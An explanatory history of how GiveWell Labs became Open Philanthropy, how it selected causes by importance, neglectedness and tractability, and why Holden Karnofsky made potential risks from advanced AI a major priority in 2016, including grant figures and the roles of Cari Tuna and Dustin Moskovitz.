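# How Open Philanthropy began and why it made AI risk a priority in 2016

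## What were GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and what was decided in 2016?

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that helps very rich donors decide what to fund. For most of its history it has worked mainly for Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began in 2011 as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In late April 2016 its leader, Holden Karnofsky, announced that potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be "a major priority" for the year, and in May he published the full case for that choice. The organisation has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history.

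### The organisations and the people

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, after trying to decide where to send their own donations. According to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, they intended it for people in the same position, who wanted to give to charities with a lot of evidence behind them but had little time for research. GiveWell still does this work, and committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Its recommendations include mosquito nets in Nigeria and childhood vaccination in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

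Good Ventures is the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. Moskovitz had left Facebook to build the software company Asana, and Tuna gave up her job as a *Wall Street Journal* reporter to work on the couple's giving. As they write in *Our Story*, they already knew they wanted to give away "the vast majority" of their wealth, but they did not know what to give it to.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. In September 2011 GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs, a research arm that would consider "any giving opportunity, no matter what form and what sector" (Karnofsky 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs*). Good Ventures joined the project, and in August 2014 the two partners renamed it Open Philanthropy. The new name was at first "only a brand" (Good Ventures, *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project*), and the project's staff formally belonged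 to GiveWell or Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy became a separate legal entity only in June 2017, so it was still part of GiveWell when it made AI risk a priority in 2016.

The two groups gave very different kinds of advice. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that GiveWell recommends charities with strong evidence to donors of all sizes, while Open Philanthropy advised a few major philanthropists and was comfortable with "debatable judgment calls" where the possible gain was large. The decision to prioritize AI risk belongs entirely to the second kind. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, Karnofsky and Tuna approved the recommendations, and the money generally came from Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor directs gifts) rather than from Open Philanthropy itself.

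Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Karnofsky and Berger were the independent organisation's first board. Berger, now chief executive, spent much of 2016 supporting the staff who made grants on criminal justice and farm animals. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy for years and left in April 2024. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

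In 2012, before he came to see AI risk as a priority, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long argument against donating to the Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to AI risk that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). 80,000 Hours (2018), a careers advice charity, listed the essay among the background reading for its interview with him.

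| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld found GiveWell |
| 2011 | Tuna and Moskovitz found Good Ventures; GiveWell launches GiveWell Labs |
| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his case against giving to the Singularity Institute |
| 2014 | GiveWell Labs becomes Open Philanthropy |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy works on a $1.2 million grant on AI risk and takes on Daniel Dewey, on trial, to explore the cause |
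| May 2016 | Karnofsky sets out the case for making AI risk a major priority |
| September 2016 | Karnofsky publishes an account of how his views on AI risk changed |
| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell |

### How Open Philanthropy chose causes

Karnofsky and many of his colleagues belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find, through evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good with given resources. Its followers support cheap, well-tested health programmes and work on remote dangers that could be catastrophic. Tuna shares much of this outlook, though she told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

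Open Philanthropy treated the choice of problem as more important than the choice of charity, whereas most donors start from a problem they already care about and then look for a good charity. It calls a problem or field that a funder might work on, such as malaria or prison sentencing, a *cause*, and a cause it has chosen to work on a *focus area*. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, staff begin with a quick study called a shallow investigation. They read background material and ask experts what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who is already working on it. A promising cause then gets a longer literature review, a draft strategy and sometimes a few exploratory grants. If it still looks good, the organisation hires someone to lead the work and commits money for several years.

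Staff judge causes by three criteria. *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. *Neglectedness* is how little attention and money the problem gets from others, on the theory that a dollar does more good where others are doing less. *Tractability* is the extent to which more money could bring progress. Staff use all three as proxies for cost-effectiveness, which the organisation ultimately wants to maximise.

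Lead poisoning, which Coefficient Giving uses as an example, does well on all three. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year. Before 2024 philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on it, while diseases with similar health burdens, such as malaria and tuberculosis, received a hundred times as much. Some remedies clearly work. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent. In 2024 Coefficient Giving launched a fund for the problem, which paid out $42 million in its first year.

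Lead is easy to assess because researchers have put a number on each criterion. Nobody could do that for AI in 2016, because there were no deaths to count and no remedy with a measured effect. Karnofsky was therefore relying much more on judgement when he credited the cause with "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". Tractability got the lowest rating of the three. Coefficient Giving has since come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which would favour a cause that, like AI, rates higher on importance than on tractability.

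A second idea made it easier to accept such a cause. In April 2016 Open Philanthropy published an essay by Karnofsky on *hits-based giving*, which means accepting that most grants may fail in the hope that a few succeed on a very large scale. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky counted them as equally good because they have the same *expected value*, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the second grant, that is 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 deaths prevented. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible gain were big enough.

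Karnofsky used historical examples to argue that long shots are worth funding. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that is now commonly credited with starting the Green Revolution, the great rise in harvests in poor countries. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was by one historian's account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky conceded that there might be survivorship bias, since people remember successes and not failures, but replied that he had not picked his examples from a huge number of candidates. This only partly answers the objection, because the cases are good evidence that a risky grant can change the world but much weaker evidence of how often that happens.

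Open Philanthropy grouped AI with pandemics as *global catastrophic risks*, meaning risks of harm large enough to threaten or set back civilisation worldwide. An earlier Open Philanthropy essay quotes the organisation's definition, which covers events that could alter the very long-term course of humanity. Extinction would qualify, but a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people might not, depending on what happened in the centuries afterwards, so the essay avoids the term.

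### What Open Philanthropy announced in 2016

On 29 April 2016, Karnofsky wrote in the annual plan, *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. On 6 May, Karnofsky (2016) published a background post on *transformative AI*, which he defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He made the full argument the same month in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he described the cause as an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist in Open Philanthropy's position.

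In that post, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on its other focus areas, "not necessarily in terms of funding" but in senior staff time, which was then the scarcer resource. He and his colleagues planned to formally review their progress in about a year and reconsider how to divide that time.

In practice, Dewey, by now the program officer for AI risk, would work on it full-time. Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who both normally worked across causes, would each give it significant time, and others would help in smaller amounts. This was a large commitment for an organisation of about a dozen people. In his annual plan, Karnofsky listed six people who spent more than half their time on Open Philanthropy at the start of 2015, and wrote that the team had roughly doubled since. He expected "major opportunity costs", above all less capacity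 for choosing new causes and improving the organisation's cost-effectiveness estimates. Open Philanthropy also set no particular goal for its scientific research programme that year, partly because senior generalists were spending their time on AI.

Karnofsky was chiefly concerned with two dangers from transformative AI. One was misuse, for example by an authoritarian government or terrorists. The other was accidents, in which a capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. He thought neither danger applied to the AI systems of 2016. He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality caused by automation, because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

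Karnofsky warned that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large sums. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning grants that staff could investigate and recommend without much work, and he admitted that by default he preferred causes with plenty of them. Open Philanthropy planned that year to talk to AI researchers, look for technical problems worth funding, support careful policy analysis, and help more people with technical training learn about the risks.

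Karnofsky did not use the phrases "top priority" or "most money" for AI in the two posts that announced the priority, though people often say the decision made AI the "top priority" and take that to mean it would get the most money. The annual plan is evidence against that reading, since it set a target of at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but no target for AI.

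Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $11 million in grants on AI risk in 2016, compared with a little over $21 million on biosecurity, about $20 million on criminal justice reform and about $15 million on farm animal welfare. The total was over $100 million, so AI risk accounted for roughly a tenth of it. That share would be smaller if the total included the $50 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for GiveWell's top charities and counted separately.

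The priority was more than talk. Karnofsky considered Open Philanthropy short of capacity relative to its funding, so its leader's attention was, in a sense, a bigger commitment than another few million dollars would have been. Outsiders can't measure that attention as they can grants, because Karnofsky said who would work on AI but gave no hours or percentages for himself or Beckstead. The claim that AI received the largest share of senior time therefore rests mostly on his word, though Dewey (2017) did say in a talk that the area was taking up a lot of senior staff time.

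By design, a change in Karnofsky's beliefs could change what Open Philanthropy worked on. In September 2016 he published *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, and in the longer Open Philanthropy document behind it he wrote that "key individuals (including myself) carry major weight" in the choice of causes.

Forbes India reported after the 2025 renaming that global health had received the largest share of the couple's giving so far. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the commitments of Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

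## How did GiveWell Labs become an independent Open Philanthropy?

GiveWell Labs began because GiveWell was running out of charities to recommend. From 2007 to 2011, its staff looked for charities that could keep expanding proven, cost-effective work as donations grew. By July 2012 they had two top charities, and Karnofsky wrote in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (2012) that he did not expect to find more soon. Only a few programmes, nearly all in global health and nutrition, had strong evidence behind them. Governments usually delivered those programmes with help from a handful of large charities, so few groups specialised in any one of them. Many charities also had no clear plans for extra money. When GiveWell asked how they would use it, they often named several possibilities and asked which one GiveWell preferred.

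The same test kept GiveWell away from policy, scientific research and the prevention of catastrophes. Karnofsky thought that funding scientific research or work on catastrophic risks might do at least as much good per dollar as funding global health. But he admitted in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012) that it seemed "extremely difficult" to tell whether a project against catastrophic risk had succeeded, because the catastrophe was unlikely even without the project. He also wrote that GiveWell knew very little about political advocacy and had no plans to recommend any in the near future.

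### The launch of GiveWell Labs

Karnofsky announced GiveWell Labs on 8 September 2011. Until then, he explained, GiveWell had chosen its fields in advance and had recommended charities without knowing how much money would follow. So it needed charities that could use almost any sum well, which ruled out most of them. Labs would be free of both limits. Labs had no staff of its own. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on it and the rest on international aid charities, as before. Donors had already committed at least $1 million, trusting GiveWell to find something worth funding.

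Karnofsky also wanted GiveWell to be useful to very rich people. In *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011), he pointed out that GiveWell influenced more $100 donors than $10,000 donors, but far fewer than a hundred times as many, so most of the money came from the larger donors. People who gave over $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects, which GiveWell had no way of recommending. GiveWell already knew one such donor well, since Tuna had joined its board that April.

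Karnofsky's main argument for considering every field was that a new donor can't tell which one is best, and committing to a guess is dangerous if the choice of field matters more than anything else. The best field can also change. He suspected that medical research for poor countries had been a great opportunity until the Gates Foundation arrived and tried to fund the best of it. But a funder who specialises learns from past failures and gets to know the right people, while one who considers everything may end up giving on a whim. Karnofsky hoped to manage without much expertise by funding other people's ideas and asking specialists for advice. Within about two years he was looking for specialists to hire.

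At first Labs looked for individual projects. *GiveWell Labs* described Karnofsky's plan to collect ideas from foundation officers, academics and GiveWell's own research, find people who could turn the best ideas into proposals, and investigate the most promising proposals in depth. In October 2011 he published the criteria. He preferred projects that had either a chance of going extremely well or a high likelihood of doing a respectable amount of good. Projects also needed either clear goals that would expose a failure or people GiveWell had confidence in, and they had to be unable to go ahead without the money. A project with enough potential could therefore qualify without the strong evidence of success that GiveWell's old test required. Handing out mosquito nets by established methods, the sort of work GiveWell usually recommended, had little of this potential.

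### Choosing causes first

GiveWell Labs soon moved from looking for projects to looking for fields. In May 2012 it published its first account of "strategic cause selection", which described how the founder or president of most big foundations seemed to choose broad fields "from the heart", after which staff planned a strategy and looked for people to fund. GiveWell's working hypothesis was that foundations gave the least thought to the choice of field, even though that choice probably explained most of the difference in how much good they did.

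Karnofsky and his colleagues had little evidence for this beyond their own impressions. They studied a published set of 100 philanthropic success stories and began reviewing the websites of the 100 largest foundations. A year later, Karnofsky (2013) reported in *GiveWell Labs Update* that it was very hard to find out what had worked and failed in past philanthropy, and that he was thinking of paying historians and journalists to investigate.

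The 2012 account listed four signs of a good cause. The first was a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be. The second was that the people who would benefit couldn't get the change by paying for it or pressing the government for it. The third was that few other strong funders worked in the field, and the fourth was that any who did were getting good results. The first three are recognisable early versions of importance and neglectedness. By May 2013 GiveWell was also asking about tractability.

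One week after that account, Karnofsky named four causes to start with: global health and nutrition, scientific research, "meta-research" (improving the incentives of academic researchers), and global catastrophic risks, including climate change. Of 82 foundations GiveWell had examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other catastrophic risk apart from climate change. Karnofsky was "not at all confident" that these four causes were the best and had chosen them partly for what GiveWell could learn from them.

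The staff's values also affected the list. Karnofsky gave animal welfare low priority because GiveWell's staff were "primarily interested in humanitarian giving". By September 2013 factory farming was a leading candidate for anyone who gave enough weight to animal suffering, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard to run a programme on it. The number of animals on farms hadn't changed much over that time. The staff could use a more systematic procedure to find out how many animals a cause affected and how little money it received, but they still had to decide how much an animal's suffering mattered.

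Karnofsky answered several of GiveWell followers' worries in *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction* (2012). Some feared that if GiveWell began designing its own projects, it might favour them over those of independent charities. Karnofsky promised to keep the two clearly separate on the website. Others thought GiveWell should stick to global health, where it still had a lot to learn. He replied that its purpose was to find the best giving opportunities, wherever they were.

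A harder problem was how GiveWell could remain systematic and transparent when it couldn't measure results. Karnofsky called this "a real risk", but thought his staff could still publish their assumptions, explain their recommendations and report on how projects went. Outsiders could then follow the reasoning, but would have little way to tell whether it was right, particularly for a cause where the results might be decades away.

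That June, GiveWell and Good Ventures also agreed to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They shared a list of priorities and divided the work by consensus, but each kept full authority over its own money (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*). GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco, where the two shared an office. Good Ventures' giving was still small. It gave $2 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2012, and GiveWell played a significant part in another $1.1 million of grants to other organisations (GiveWell, 2013).

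### From 20-hour studies to program officers

By the spring of 2013 Karnofsky had spent less time on Labs than he had hoped, but he had decided to study causes. GiveWell (2013) defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people and organisations involved are likely to deal with one another, and where an evaluator needs overlapping knowledge to judge them.

GiveWell had learned that it couldn't judge a project without knowing the field around it. When staff considered a grant to the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical research, they already knew its work very well, but they still had to survey the other funders to get a basic sense of its situation. In fields they knew less well, their opinions of a project changed sharply with each new piece of information.

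GiveWell also came to believe that a funder may have to commit to a cause before good projects appear. A field may have no projects ready for funding only because nobody has offered to pay for any. Karnofsky relied on this idea in 2016, when he made AI risk a priority despite seeing few grants ready to make. The idea is reasonable, but it makes a bad choice of cause harder to spot, because a funder who finds nothing to support can always decide to wait longer.

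As a shortcut, GiveWell had tried joining projects that large foundations had already chosen. Good Ventures committed $1 million to one with the Gates Foundation. Karnofsky learned that foundation staff find grants chiefly by getting to know everyone in a field, but he found the projects hard to evaluate, both beforehand and afterwards. The case for them rested largely on the other foundation's judgement. GiveWell therefore decided to study many causes briefly and a few at length.

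| Level | Effort | What staff wanted to learn | Progress by September 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | About 20 hours, sometimes much more | What the problem is, what anyone could do about it, who else works on it | Ten reports published |
| Medium | About three months | Who the main players and funders are, and what they disagree about | One report published, on open science; two nearly finished, on geoengineering and criminal justice |
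| Deep | Open-ended, probably with grants | Which people and projects to fund | Seven candidate causes, none yet begun |

Berger led the early studies and aimed to finish about one shallow report a month. At that rate, he would have needed more than eight years to cover the list of about 100 possible causes in GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013). GiveWell hoped to pay outside experts to do the three-month studies but could not find suitable ones, so its own staff did those too.

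The seven candidates for a "deep dive" were labour mobility, geoengineering research, criminal justice reform, factory farming, open science, malaria control, and the history of philanthropy. AI was not among them. In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky (2013) explained that he and his colleagues were "learning how to learn", and that they often favoured a cause because they had a workable plan for studying it and someone suited to the job. He did not claim that these were the seven best causes in the world. The ladder therefore narrowed the field, but which causes reached the top depended a good deal on chance.

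Investigating a cause in depth required people who could work on it full-time. In October 2013, Karnofsky wrote in *Deep Investigations of New Causes* (2013) that the staff had been discussing the idea of a "program officer", a specialist who would get to know the people, organisations and literature of a single field. GiveWell could not spare any of its generalists for this role, and did not yet know anyone it was ready to hire. In the meantime, Karnofsky proposed paying candidates as consultants and making quick grants of around $100,000 to see what happened.

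This was a big change for GiveWell, which had always insisted on investigating a grant thoroughly before making it. Karnofsky reasoned that he had plenty of money and very few staff. Fifty projects at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, less than one percent of what Good Ventures expected to give away over its lifetime. He thought the money would be well spent if it taught GiveWell something useful or prepared a grantee to use more. He expected many projects to lead to very little, and planned to stop following up on those.

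Open Philanthropy's "stretch goal" for 2014 was to commit substantial money over several years to causes in American policy and global catastrophic risks. Staff already knew both areas reasonably well and wanted practice in building a programme. In June, GiveWell hired Shayna Strom from the White House as director of U.S. policy, and she began GiveWell's most detailed investigations so far, on labour mobility and criminal justice. By March 2015, staff had chosen their working priorities within U.S. policy and global catastrophic risks and were moving from researching causes to the next stage, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project*.

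At the start of 2015, six people worked mainly on the project: Karnofsky, Tuna, Berger, Beckstead, Howie Lempel and David Roodman. Lempel worked with Berger on hiring and choosing causes, and Roodman reviewed research. During the year, the team hired its first three program officers for particular causes: Chloe Cockburn for criminal justice reform, Bollard for farm animals and Dewey for AI.

Karnofsky described the program officer's job in a June 2017 talk (transcript in GiveWell 2017). Program officers proposed the strategy and the grants for their cause, and he and Tuna questioned them and gave final approval. About half of a program officer's money was supposed to go to grants that Karnofsky and Tuna actively agreed with, 40 percent could go to grants they found plausible but weren't convinced by, and the last 10 percent could go to grants that made no sense to them. Karnofsky wanted program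 officers to be able to act on knowledge they couldn't easily explain to him.

### A new name and another pair of donors

GiveWell and Good Ventures, partners for over two years, renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) explained that they wanted a name that didn't belong to only one of them. They also wanted to distance the project from GiveWell, because it was becoming "extremely different" from the search for proven charities. The word "open" referred both to considering many causes and to publishing their reasoning. Karnofsky described the new brand as a step towards possibly having two organisations, so he was already considering a separation nearly two years before he made AI risk a priority.

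One reader asked how much of GiveWell's reputation the new project should inherit. Karnofsky replied in the comments on the GiveWell blog that he wanted people to know Open Philanthropy's staff were capable of GiveWell's kind of analysis but would sometimes choose not to do it. He expected some people to trust both brands and others to trust GiveWell far more.

Another reader objected that the new website committed the project to the view that economic development and new technology had greatly improved human life and would probably continue to do so. Karnofsky defended the statement as important to how the staff set priorities. He was willing to change his mind, but thought that a realistic chance of doing so would require an enormous amount of work, and that the time would be better spent on other things.

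In April 2015 Open Philanthropy gained a second pair of donors, Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and his fiancée, Kaitlyn Trigger. They committed $750,000 over two years, with 10 percent for running the project and 90 percent spread evenly across its grants. Trigger got a desk in the office and planned to spend about two days a week there, attending meetings and reading internal correspondence. The couple had suggested the arrangement. GiveWell liked the idea because it thought donors would find Open Philanthropy's reasoning much harder to absorb than the case for a top charity, and might need to see the work up close.

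The partnership did not make Open Philanthropy any less dependent on its main donors. The grant portion was $675,000 over two years, less than one percent of what Open Philanthropy recommended in 2016 alone. Karnofsky told GiveWell's board in June 2016 that he intended to look for other funders, but that the project was still a long way from spending Tuna and Moskovitz's money. His remarks come from *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting* (2016), an outsider's rough transcript of the published recording.

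### The growth of giving

Open Philanthropy spent its first years choosing causes and hiring people, and gave away relatively little. In 2015 it recommended less than $20 million in grants. In 2016 the total was over $100 million, excluding GiveWell's top charities, though the team had hardly grown. Karnofsky had set the main goal for the year as making more grants rather than hiring more people. His 2016 figure counts grants that he and Tuna had approved, some of which still needed a final agreement or further checks, so it isn't the same as the amount paid out that year.

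Giving was still small relative to the couple's fortune. While the staff were learning, they aimed to keep total grants below about 5 percent of available capital each year, and they expected to stay under that limit in 2016, according to Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later 2016 Update* (2016). In 2017 Open Philanthropy again recommended well over $100 million, plus about $90 million for GiveWell's top charities and for grants meant to develop new ones, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*.

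### The separation of June 2017

Open Philanthropy became legally independent on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky wrote that if it and GiveWell had met for the first time that year, they would not have decided to merge. They used different criteria and procedures, and by 2016 most of their staff worked almost entirely for one or the other. Their public association also caused problems for both. Some people seeking grants from Open Philanthropy thought they needed GiveWell's level of evidence, and Open Philanthropy's more debatable work could damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial.

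The new organisation was a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a charity. A private foundation would have let donors deduct its running costs from their taxes, but would have restricted the time its staff could spend on anything other than grants to ordinary charities. Open Philanthropy had already recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes meat substitutes from plants, and a contribution to a housing advocacy group in Washington that did not have ordinary charitable status. Karnofsky could also imagine recommending political donations, for example to candidates for district attorney who favoured criminal justice reform. He decided this freedom mattered more than the tax benefit. The LLC did not expect to make a profit, and pledged to give any profit from its first three years to GiveWell's top charities.

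Three members of GiveWell's board, Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld, were going to run the company that wanted to buy part of GiveWell, so the board left them out of its discussions and votes on the sale. Four other members negotiated the terms with help from outside lawyers and a valuation firm. The members without a conflict approved the deal unanimously on 25 April. GiveWell sold the assets, including intellectual property, for $2.65 million. Karnofsky and 14 other employees moved to the new company. He gave up his job as GiveWell's co-executive director, which left Hassenfeld in sole charge.

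Much else stayed the same. Five days after the separation, Karnofsky told the audience at GiveWell's research event that "nothing really changes overnight". The two organisations kept sharing an office, on a lease that ran until March 2019. About nine GiveWell employees still did some work for Open Philanthropy, and Hassenfeld still spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it. Tuna and Karnofsky remained on GiveWell's board.

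The two groups' daily work had been growing more separate for years. In June 2016 Hassenfeld told the board that 15 of the 38 full-time staff worked for Open Philanthropy, 15 worked for GiveWell and eight did administrative work for both. By his rough estimate, Open Philanthropy already accounted for two thirds of the costs. GiveWell missed its goal of completing the transfer by the end of 2016, but by then the staff were in effect working as two teams. So the people who made AI risk a priority in May 2016 were already running a separate operation in practice, though not yet legally.

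The separation made more difference to oversight. GiveWell's board had several members who neither worked for Open Philanthropy nor funded it, while the LLC's first board consisted only of its donors, its leaders and Hassenfeld. The outsiders had not been a strong check, though. At the June 2016 meeting, one member complained that he could not provide meaningful oversight from the budget papers, and Hassenfeld agreed, according to *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting*.

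The separation also meant that Open Philanthropy, as an LLC, no longer had to file the public tax forms that American non-profits do. GiveWell normally published recordings of its board meetings, and the outsider who transcribed this one worried that Open Philanthropy might not keep to the same standard after it left. Karnofsky promised to keep publishing the reasoning behind major decisions and many grants. GiveWell did not record the meeting that approved the separation, citing confidentiality, but it published detailed minutes.

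According to GiveWell (2017), as of December 2025 Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's. GiveWell caps the support it takes from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20 percent of its operating costs.

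## What part did Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna play in choosing causes?

Tuna helped choose Open Philanthropy's causes from the start, as a full-time researcher as well as a donor. Moskovitz provided the money and left most of the work to her. The AI priority does not seem to have come from either of them, since both have said they were slower to worry about AI than the people they were funding.

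### Where the money came from

Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook, which he joined largely by chance. In his second year at Harvard, he joined a group of students who were going to live together, including Mark Zuckerberg, whom he didn't know. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he recalled that he first helped by setting up an email server. He did much more once the site began to spread to other colleges, and he became its first chief technology officer. He left in 2008 to found Asana. Asana's shares did not trade publicly until September 2020, so the wealth behind Open Philanthropy in 2016 probably still came mostly from Facebook.

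That wealth was growing much faster than the couple gave it away. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Forbes estimated Moskovitz's net worth at $5.2 billion in late 2013. A year later, Forbes put it at $8.1 billion. *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, a Washington Post profile (Cha, 2014), reported that the couple had by then given nearly $45 million through their foundation.

Tuna grew up in Evansville, Indiana, where she founded her high school's Amnesty International chapter, and studied political science at Yale. She was a new reporter in the *Wall Street Journal*'s San Francisco bureau when a friend set her up on a blind date with Moskovitz in 2009. In December 2010 the couple signed the Giving Pledge, a campaign by Bill Gates and Warren Buffett that asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity. He was 26 and she was 25, which made them the youngest couple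 to sign. Tuna left the *Journal* in 2011 to work on the giving full time, because Moskovitz was busy with Asana. They married in October 2013.

### How Tuna found GiveWell

Most of the people Tuna asked for advice told her to pick a cause she was passionate about or that affected her personally. They pointed to Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to schools in Newark, New Jersey, and to the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had given $150 million for research on Parkinson's disease and carries a gene that raises his risk of it.

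Tuna told Cha that donors who only follow a passion are "leaving a lot of opportunity for impact on the table". She also told Forbes India that most donors come from fairly rich and healthy circumstances, so if they all fund what they know, philanthropy will miss some of the best chances to help people who are poor or ill.

She found another approach in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues that rich people have a duty to give, and to give where their money will do the most good. Tuna first heard of GiveWell from the book, according to *Cari Tuna*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

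In 2011 a mutual friend introduced Tuna to Karnofsky, and they met for brunch when he was visiting the Bay Area, she recalled in *Giving in the Light of Reason*, a 2018 profile in Stanford Social Innovation Review. They talked about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that iodized salt can prevent very cheaply. In *A Letter From Our Founders*, Moskovitz and Tuna describe an early conversation with Karnofsky about iodine as a turning point, because it made them wonder how many similar problems there were.

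Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April. Good Ventures made its first grant, of $50,000, to GiveWell, and decided the same year to give another $1.1 million to charities that GiveWell recommended.

Tuna also kept looking beyond GiveWell. She spent about a year interviewing philanthropists, charity staff and advisers, and posted notes on more than 100 conversations online. In June 2012 Karnofsky wrote that she had ended the year thinking GiveWell's research was at least as good as any foundation research she had seen. He was reporting praise for his own organisation, but Tuna's actions support his account. When GiveWell moved to San Francisco, she offered it free space in Good Ventures' office.

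Tuna also made what she called learning grants, which helped pay for established foundations' projects so that she could see how those foundations worked. One was the $1 million that Good Ventures gave alongside the Gates Foundation. It went to Population Services International, a health charity, to slow the spread of resistance to a malaria drug in Myanmar, and was Good Ventures' second-largest grant at the time. In April 2013 Tuna reported on Good Ventures' website that the project was going more slowly than expected. Good Ventures also paid GiveWell and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, to study what past philanthropy had achieved.

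### What the two sides had in common

When Karnofsky announced in June 2012 that GiveWell and Good Ventures would work as a single team, he listed three values they shared that he thought few others held. Both wanted to do as much good as possible "from a global-humanitarian perspective", would consider any group and any cause, and wanted philanthropy to be more transparent and open to criticism.

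These values ruled out starting from a donor's home town or old university, but they left many questions open, including how to compare a child alive today with people who might live centuries from now. In December 2014, Tuna told Cha that she wanted to think about future people as well as present ones. That view makes any risk of extinction look far more important.

The couple's position on animals is harder to date. In their letter, Moskovitz and Tuna write that they came to philanthropy recognising the worth of "all people and animals". But the 2012 list mentions only a humanitarian aim, and that year Karnofsky gave animal welfare low priority. The letter may describe the couple's later views better than their original ones.

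Tuna said that Moskovitz naturally had more appetite for risk than she did, and that feeling like a steward of the money made her cautious. She tried to resist that caution.

### Who decided what

Tuna did much of the research on causes herself. In 2011 she started a list in a Google document and added causes as she thought of them, including malaria, microfinance, marijuana policy, the arts and nuclear security. It grew to hundreds of entries and became the spreadsheet that the team used to compare causes. At the end of 2014, according to Cha, Tuna was one of four full-time researchers who divided the topics among themselves. That November she gathered about a dozen policy experts at a Washington hotel to discuss projects she was thinking of funding. Stanford Social Innovation Review names Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger as the leaders of the whole process of choosing causes.

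It isn't clear whether Tuna or GiveWell came up with the criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Forbes India credits Tuna's year of interviews with helping her settle on them. But GiveWell had published an early version by May 2012, when the two teams were already working closely together, so they probably developed the criteria jointly.

GiveWell and Good Ventures were equals in principle, but most of the money for the new causes belonged to Good Ventures. GiveWell's staff could study a cause for as long as they liked, but they could fund it on a large scale only if Moskovitz and Tuna agreed. If someone brought Tuna a request in a field that GiveWell was handling, she would pass it on rather than judge it herself. Karnofsky wrote that they had not yet had a disagreement they couldn't resolve.

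Single grants went through a more definite procedure, which Karnofsky described to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A program officer wrote an internal case for the grant, which had to include the best argument against it and some predictions with probabilities. Karnofsky and Tuna then reviewed it. They tried to keep the number of people who could block a grant as small as possible, and Tuna was one of them.

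As far as Karnofsky's description shows, Moskovitz had no regular part in this review. He told Stratechery that he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers but didn't have time to argue his side while running Asana. He stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025 partly to spend more time on such questions.

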